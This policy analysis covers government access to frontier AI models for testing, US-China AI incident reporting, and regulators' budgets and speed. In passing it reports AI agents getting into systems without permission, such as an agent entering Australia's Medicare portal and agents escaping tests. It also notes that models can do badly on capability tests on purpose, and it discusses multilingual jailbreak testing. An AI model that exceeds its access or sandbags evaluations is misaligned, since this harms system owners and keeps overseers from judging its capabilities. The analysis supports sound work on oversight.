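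Someone would also have to check that companies had reached the required level, because a developer can easily overestimate its own security. Inspectors would learn more by trying to steal the weights than by sending a questionnaire. But every outsider with access to the weights, including a government, gives thieves another possible way to get them. The European Commission can demand a model's weights for testing, so its testers need to protect them at least as well as the developer does.

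## Do governments share access, tests and warnings?

Governments share test methods fairly freely, but access to unreleased American models depends on the US government as well as the developers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, then reportedly dropped the request within weeks. Also in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By early December, neither government had publicly explained how it would work.

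### The September request

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the White House's cybersecurity policy. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico reported the request on 24 September and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An unnamed American official said the US government wanted to review new models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

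As in the review under Executive Order 14409, the US government would see a model first, and AISI would wait with the other trusted partners. There is a case for this when a model is very good at hacking, because each additional organisation with access increases the risk that something goes wrong, as AISI's July test showed. But if the American review lasts until the release date, AISI can't start looking for flaws in the safeguards until attackers also have access to the model.

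Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to a group of American organisations. Mint reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee but added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. US agencies may have tested Astra first, so AISI's test does not disprove the American official's claim about a standing policy.

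It is also unclear whether the White House's request is why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to the Bloomberg report in Business Standard. But the company had good reason to comply with any such request, because the government had forced two of its models offline in June and reserved the right to do so again. After Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

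The British government played down the dispute in public, saying that it was working closely with Washington and the companies and that no country could tackle these risks alone. Meanwhile Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied the Americans to change their minds. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that they had reversed course, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Washington does not seem to have explained the reversal.

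On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence that the dispute was over, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's December results are better evidence, since they included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI apparently has not said whether it received Mythos 5.1.

Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was right to be cautious, because even a legal right of access might not have helped AISI in September. If Britain had threatened to fine Anthropic for withholding the model, and Washington had threatened another export ban for sharing it, Anthropic would almost certainly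 have obeyed Washington. The European Commission could face the same problem when it demands access to an American model.

The two countries' institutes work together on methods. They agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests jointly (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), and this July they both tested Kimi K3. But anyone can download Kimi K3, so Washington didn't have to give Britain access to it. Britain can probably best protect its access to other models if AISI keeps finding flaws that American testers miss, which would give the White House a reason to let it see the next one.

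### What the network of institutes does

AISI and CAISI also belong to an international network of institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety" but describes the network's work fairly well, because the members mostly compare ways of testing models.

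In a small first pilot in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to find out how separate teams could get comparable results from the same model.

A second exercise, led by Singapore in early 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers used two open-weight models and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked the grading.

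The strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. This matters even to countries where almost everyone speaks English, because an attacker can use software to translate a forbidden request. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in English but only 80% in Swahili, a determined attacker will use Swahili and face the lower refusal rate.

The AI grader and the human reviewers also sometimes disagreed. An institute that relied on automatic grading could therefore report a model as safe in Telugu when a Telugu speaker would have seen that it wasn't. The testers concluded that translations had to fit the local culture and that human graders needed clearer instructions.

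In July 2025 the network moved on to testing AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether the agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and Britain led the tests of hacking. The tests covered both closed and open-weight models. The members were mainly trying to improve their testing methods, so the results are weak evidence of which model was safest.

The network has no power over developers and cannot make one member share a model, a test result or a warning with another. Britain and the United States were both members when the White House made its September request. China is not a member, although several leading open-weight developers are based there.

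Some members have much more experience than others. After Britain's institute, Singapore's, based at Nanyang Technological University, has contributed the most to the joint exercises. Canada's opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It mainly funds research, but it also took part in the tests of languages and agents.

Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, about seven months before an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare portal. The institute is supposed to test models and advise regulators, but it cannot give developers orders. India, which was not a founding member of the network, announced an institute in January 2025 that works through universities and research centres. Its early projects included work on bias and deepfake detection. None of these four institutes appears to have published tests of an unreleased frontier model, as AISI has.

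### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been discussing an emergency channel for AI since 2023. Their talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Four attendees said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

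Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. In September the two governments discussed AI during trade negotiations, which Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) called their first dialogue on the subject. It was the first within the trade talks, though they had already met in Switzerland. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each side published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

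| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |

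Trump said Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference in wording hardly matters now, but it could cause trouble later if one government argued that an incident involving an ordinary model didn't count.

The second exchange was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. By early December there was no public confirmation that it took place. The officials may have met without announcing it, but they would normally issue at least a short statement after a dialogue meant to build trust.

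Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. No written statement from the meeting includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it would be hard to hold either side to it.

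### What would count as an incident?

Ten days before the talks were due, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Outside experts disagree about when one country should warn the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an alert could follow whenever an AI agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the US think tank the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

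The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give each government more chances to spot a pattern before anyone gets hurt. Both governments would also have to admit embarrassing failures more often, and a rival could learn something from each admission about what an unreleased model can do. Starting with serious harm seems more realistic, provided the threshold also covers attempts that could easily have caused it.

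Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has published a more detailed agenda, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It says the two sides need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side doesn't report. The last item is the hardest, because neither country would let the other punish it. The most a government could probably do is withhold its own warnings in return.

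The channel would also be only the last link in a chain. Suppose an American developer's agent gets out of a test and into the computers of a Chinese power company:

1. The developer has to notice.
2. It has to tell the US government.
3. Officials have to decide that the event is serious enough.
4. They alert Beijing, and Chinese officials warn the power company.

A hotline speeds up only the fourth step. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took more than six weeks to notice what its agent had done. The second step is also unreliable, because no federal law generally requires American developers to report agent incidents. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times, but the task force cannot enforce this. Triolo says both countries need reporting systems at home before they can warn each other.

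Meanwhile, the power company's engineers would see an intrusion from American computers, and their government might take it for an American attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel could be most valuable for telling the two apart, since a quick call might prevent retaliation. But a government behind a real attack could also claim it was an accident, so Chinese officials would want evidence, such as the agent's logs, which might reveal secrets about the model. The governments could agree in advance on a minimum set of facts to share, such as when the agent acted, which systems it reached and whether it is still running.

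### Can there be common standards without global rules?

Britain wants to go beyond deals between pairs of countries. At the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He said this would be the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

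Britain's G20 presidency will not itself oblige anyone to share anything, because G20 declarations are not legally binding and normally need the support of every member, including the United States and China. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI publishes assessments of the evidence but cannot demand test results from companies or governments.

Binding global rules may well fail, because officials would struggle to check whether a secret laboratory abroad was following them, and negotiators could spend years on tests that new models make outdated in months. Competition between countries adds to the difficulty. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest September agreement may be near the limit of what the two countries can currently manage.

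Common standards for measurement are a more modest aim. They would specify how to run a test and report the result, and each government would still decide how to respond. If two institutes set different token limits, their scores for the same model may not be comparable. With common settings, a small country could rely on another institute's results, and developers could avoid repeating similar tests for each government.

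The Trump administration does not seem to object to this kind of cooperation in principle. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices with China on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes going further and discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Washington would probably resist international requirements of this kind, since its own review of new models is voluntary.

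The United States would do better to help write measurement standards than to stay out, though it also has some reason to be suspicious of them, because another government can write them into its law. If it stayed out, Britain and the EU could still write standards, and American developers would have to follow any that became law there.

Warnings need even less international agreement. If the United States and China each made their developers notify the owners of any systems, at home or abroad, that their AI agents break into, a country like Australia could hear about a break-in without a treaty, a G20 declaration or a hotline.

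## Is government action keeping pace with the technology?

Governments pay far more attention to AI than they did a few years ago, but the bodies that examine frontier models are still small, and new rules often take years to come into force. Authorities that already have the necessary powers can act much faster. The US Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, while the EU could not fine developers of frontier models until about 64 months after it proposed the AI Act.

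### What the counts leave out

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's HAI research institute, found that the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country. South Korea was second with 17, and China passed one.

Researchers compiled these figures by searching legislative websites automatically for terms such as "machine learning", analysing the texts with AI and checking the results by hand, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026). They count each enacted law once, regardless of how much of it concerns AI.

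This method counts only one law for China. It leaves out the rule that makes Chinese companies register public chatbots, probably because the rule comes from a regulator rather than the legislature. The list of countries also has no entry for the EU, which passed the AI Act.

American states passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 131 for 2024, so growth may be slowing, if the two editions' counts are comparable. Few of these laws concern frontier models. Many deal with companion chatbots, deepfakes or discrimination, and one of the best known, Montana's Right to Compute Act, limits the government's power to restrict computing. A law can also be counted long before it has any effect. Colorado's governor signed an act on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, and a year later the legislature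 postponed the act's main deadlines to mid-2026.

The count of federal regulations is also flawed, because it goes up when the government removes rules. Of the 58 that Stanford HAI recorded for 2025, 28 came from the president's office, including the order that replaced President Biden's AI safety policy with a less restrictive one.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| National laws | 11 in G20 countries in 2025, none in 2016 | Rules made by agencies, and how much each law matters |
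| US state laws | 150 in 2025 | Whether they cover frontier models or are in force |
| US federal regulations | 58 in 2025, one in 2016 | Whether they add duties or remove them |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 102 in 2025, five in 2017 | Whether Congress does anything afterwards |
| Budget | $10 million a year for CAISI | What the money buys, and help from other agencies |
| Staff | About 35 to 40 people in the EU's AI safety unit | Their skills, and what they are allowed to see |
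| Published evaluations | A handful of named models on AISI's blog | Tests that stay private |
| Time from event to response | Three days for Fable 5 | Whether the response was right |

The number of witnesses peaked at 131 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. By this measure, Congress paid less attention in 2025 than in 2023, even though the models had improved a great deal.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) lists situational awareness, policy agility and incident response as the key capacities for managing AI risks. The number of laws passed is a poor measure of any of them. Budgets and staff numbers are more useful, since a government can't examine a model without people who know how to do it.

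### Money and people

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it did in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ reported that Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for the centre, out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research.

AISI says its budget is £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer writes that AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI. These estimates differ because of a $10 million loan CAISI received from a federal technology fund. CAISI is spreading the loan over two years, which brings its total for this year to about $15 million. AISI also has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government supercomputers.

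Congress may narrow the gap a little. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, but House rules stopped the committee from going above $20 million. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science official, agreed that CAISI could use more money. He said people with the skills to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested they might join the government for "tours of duty".

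The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricted Fable 5 and can ban models, has over 20 times the budget of the office that can assess whether a model is dangerous. The Senate Appropriations Committee lists $235 million for BIS in 2026, and the committee's proposal for 2027, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would raise this to $414.2 million. Most of that money has nothing to do with AI models, because BIS controls exports of all kinds.

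Developers have far more money than either. Stanford HAI found that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, or about $28,600 for every dollar that CAISI received. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI alone pledged $1 billion to help water companies, local governments, banks and others use its cybersecurity models. The company intends recipients to use this support within six months, according to *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026). CAISI would need a century to spend $1 billion at its present rate. The pledge will probably cost OpenAI less than that, however, because part of it is discounted access to the company's own products.

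Testing a model costs far less than building one, so these ratios make the problem look more hopeless than it is. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, the median run cost $168. The main expense was the five months that skilled people spent building the network. An extra $50 million a year would be trivial to a frontier developer but would transform CAISI, if it could hire the staff.

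Europe has a similar shortage. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit in late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37. The official figure is "over 40", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. The exact number hardly matters, because all of these are far below what outsiders recommend. A report by the think tank Pour Demain calls for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

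The AI Office began adding 38 people in July, which will help, but not all of them will work on catastrophic risks. They will also monitor fake photos and sexually explicit images, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The EU's fixed pay scales slow recruitment, and the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, when the EU wrote its Code of Practice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted in October that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace of enforcement and the resources for it.

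### How far models move while officials wait

Time horizon, which AISI uses for its hacking tests, also offers a rough way to compare how fast models improve with how fast governments make laws. METR, the non-profit that made the measure popular, uses a 50% success rate instead of AISI's 80%. It estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's results on tasks of different lengths. A two-hour horizon on METR's measure means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

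Recent estimates suggest that the best models' horizon doubles about every four months, while the average since 2019 is closer to seven.

Illinois' governor signed its frontier AI law in July 2026, and the law's audit requirement starts in January 2028, about 18 months later. In that time the horizon would grow as follows:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
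|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23-fold | 23 hours |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate for hacking) | 3.8 | 14-fold | 14 hours |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6-fold | 6 hours |

A small change in the doubling time changes these figures a lot, so no single one is a sound basis for planning. METR considers measurements above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the trend could slow or speed up before 2028.

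The length of the tasks an AI agent can complete does not measure how dangerous it is. An agent that can work for a week on an accounting program is probably less dangerous than one that needs an hour to break into a hospital's computer systems. Task length also does not show whether a model follows its instructions or how good its safeguards are.

Auditors under the Illinois law will examine whatever models the companies have in 2028, so it would also be wrong to call the law 23 times out of date. A duty to hire an auditor, protect weights or report an incident makes as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one, and usually more. Specific tests and thresholds do go out of date, as AISI found when two models beat the network it had expected to last through 2026.

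Epoch AI found that, up to June 2026, the leading model typically kept its lead for about 49 days. The voluntary American review of new models can last up to 30 days, or 61% of that time. The 14 days that some industry officials wanted would be 29%, and the 90 days in the draft that Trump rejected would be 184%, so a model could lose its lead before trusted partners saw it.

These percentages explain why companies fought over the number of days. They overstate what each company loses if all the leading developers submit their models, because they all wait and their relative positions hardly change. But a company that waits while a rival does not could lose most of its lead, which is a good argument for making the review compulsory, or at least for keeping it short while it is voluntary.

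Legislatures often set deadlines without much thought for how fast AI is advancing. In November, Senate appropriators proposed that the Treasury brief them, within 180 days of their bill becoming law, on AI models that exploit unknown flaws at banks, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. At AISI's estimated rate, the length of hacking task that models can complete would more than double in those 180 days.

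### Are governments always slow?

| Starting point | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | US export order | 3 days |
| Trump signs Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) | CISA's directive on fixing software flaws | 8 days |
| The EU's powers over developers take effect (2 August 2026) | First formal questions, by Mätzler's dating | 22 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack on it (16 July 2026) | American guidance on agent incidents | 92 days |
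| Same | British clause on AI agents, not yet law by December | 95 days |
| Illinois' governor signs SB 315 (July 2026) | Audit requirement starts | About 18 months |
| European Commission proposes the AI Act (April 2021) | Power to fine developers of general-purpose models | About 64 months |

The quickest responses all used powers that officials already had. Creating new powers takes longer, and some of the delay is deliberate. About 24 months of the AI Act's 64-month timeline came after it entered into force in August 2024, to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

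A government's measured speed also depends on the starting point. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI 84 days after it happened, so the government looks much faster if its response is measured from that day rather than from the break-in.

The government could probably have issued the Fable 5 order quickly and still treated Anthropic fairly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick published no reasons or criteria and held no hearing, which probably saved time. But CISA published a directive covering more than a hundred agencies, with its criteria, eight days after the president asked for it. Explaining a restriction on one company's models should have taken less work. The models then stayed offline for about 18 days, long enough to publish an explanation and hear Anthropic's side.

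In the haste, CAISI's own tests of the models also seem to have counted for little. An office with more money and a role defined in law might have given ministers an answer they trusted within the same three days. If so, better preparation would have made the decision both faster and fairer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma that still shapes this debate. When a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and others call the related gap between fast-changing technologies and slow-changing laws the "pacing problem".

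The AI Act ran into both halves of the dilemma. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their uses, such as hiring or marking exams, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, negotiators had to add such rules to a law they had been discussing for more than a year. If they had finished sooner, the law might not have had these rules. By the time the rules were enforceable, businesses all over Europe were already using the models.

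Open-weight models are an extreme case, because the period in which a government can change course may end on the day of release.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this would mean rules that officials can update and that expire unless renewed, and releases that begin with a small group of users. His advice does not support simply waiting, since leaving a technology alone can also be hard to reverse.

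Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that change often comes in short spurts of legislation after something frightening happens. That fits 2026, when Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face attack prompted most of the new measures. A law written after a scare may deal mainly with that scare. The American review, for example, covers only hacking because it followed a model that was good at hacking.

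### Rules that can keep up

One remedy is for legislatures to set the goals and let an agency write and update the details. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, while California's technology department can only advise the legislature to change the one in state law. The European approach seems better for rules that depend on the current technology. It gives unelected officials more power, though, and works only if they have the expertise to use it. In the United States, Congress would also have to say clearly what it was delegating, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

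Another is the capability trigger, a duty that begins when a model can do something specific, such as complete a certain simulated attack. Legislators could agree now on strict rules for very dangerous models, and nobody would have to follow them until such a model existed. This partly answers the objection that early rules burden harmless products. But it makes the law depend on tests, which can miss a capability, including when a model does badly on purpose. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. A sensible law would combine a capability trigger with a compute or spending threshold, so that one misleading test result could not exempt a model.

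Licensed auditors could add capacity faster than government hiring can. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Illinois will similarly require developers to have an independent auditor. Licensed auditors could pay market salaries, which would ease the problem Kratsios described.

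Private auditors would also depend on the companies they judge. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose products they rated, and gave top ratings to many products that later failed. If CAISI assigned auditors instead of letting companies choose them, the auditors would have much less reason to be lenient. CAISI would still need enough staff to repeat some of the tests itself, so private auditors can't fully replace public ones.

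Industry already has a growing influence on lawmakers. Stanford HAI found that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in the 2017–2018 Congress to 37% in the one that began in 2025. The government share fell from 35% to 10%, and the academic share from 26% to 15%. Companies know the most about their own models, so it makes sense to ask them. But if most of the expert witnesses work for the companies, legislators will struggle to tell a practical objection from a self-interested one. Short stints at CAISI might create the same problem, unless staff have to wait before joining a company whose models they tested.

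### The case against hurrying

Critics of quick regulation can point to AI legislation that lawmakers delayed or scaled back. Colorado delayed its AI act because legislators wanted more time to revise it, and Texas removed most private companies' duties from its AI bill before passing it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses and tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards, according to Lawfare. Lawmakers have since agreed to a delay, which does not change the rules for general-purpose models.

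These are good reasons to avoid detailed rules for uses that nobody understands yet, but weaker reasons to oppose the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require companies to write down what they do and report what goes wrong. If such a law proves unnecessary, the downside is some paperwork. These laws also give legislators information they need to write better rules later, which eases the first half of Collingridge's dilemma.

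Others worry that attention to catastrophic risks will crowd out work on harms that people already suffer. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. She said the regulator should not choose its work based on headlines. The AI Office has only a few dozen specialists, so investigating escaped agents leaves them less time for work on discrimination or privacy.

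Legislatures, though, have done more about present harms than about frontier risks. The most prominent federal AI law of 2025 dealt with intimate images shared without consent, and many state laws protect consumers and children. The two sets of problems also need different experts. A network security specialist would be little help in a case about biased hiring software, so taking money from one team to fund the other would be a poor solution, while larger budgets would help both.

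### Slowing the technology instead

If governments can't move fast enough, slowing AI development could give them more time. After this year's incidents, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all called for a coordinated slowdown. If the doubling time for task length went from four months to eight, task length would grow about 5-fold instead of 23-fold in the 18 months before Illinois' audit requirement starts.

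There are serious objections to a slowdown. Users would wait longer for the benefits, including tools that find software flaws before attackers do. The leading companies would have the most to gain, because nobody could overtake them. An agreement between competitors to slow down might break competition law unless a government approved or required it. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones could catch up, which would make a slowdown harder to justify in Washington.

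An international agreement would deal with the last objection, and some governments are moving towards one. Finland and Norway want to create an international body to oversee AI safety. Uuk reports that another 20 countries have signed the proposal and that the EU supports it. But Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and a limit on training would be hard to enforce without the United States and China.

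Officials would also need to check whether a company had slowed down, so they would have to know what it trains and how it uses its unreleased models. Most governments don't have that access today, or the staff to make use of it. Without them, a slowdown would give governments more time but wouldn't make them any better at using it. Both are worth paying for even if nobody agrees to slow down, because they would also help governments supervise companies that are working at full speed.
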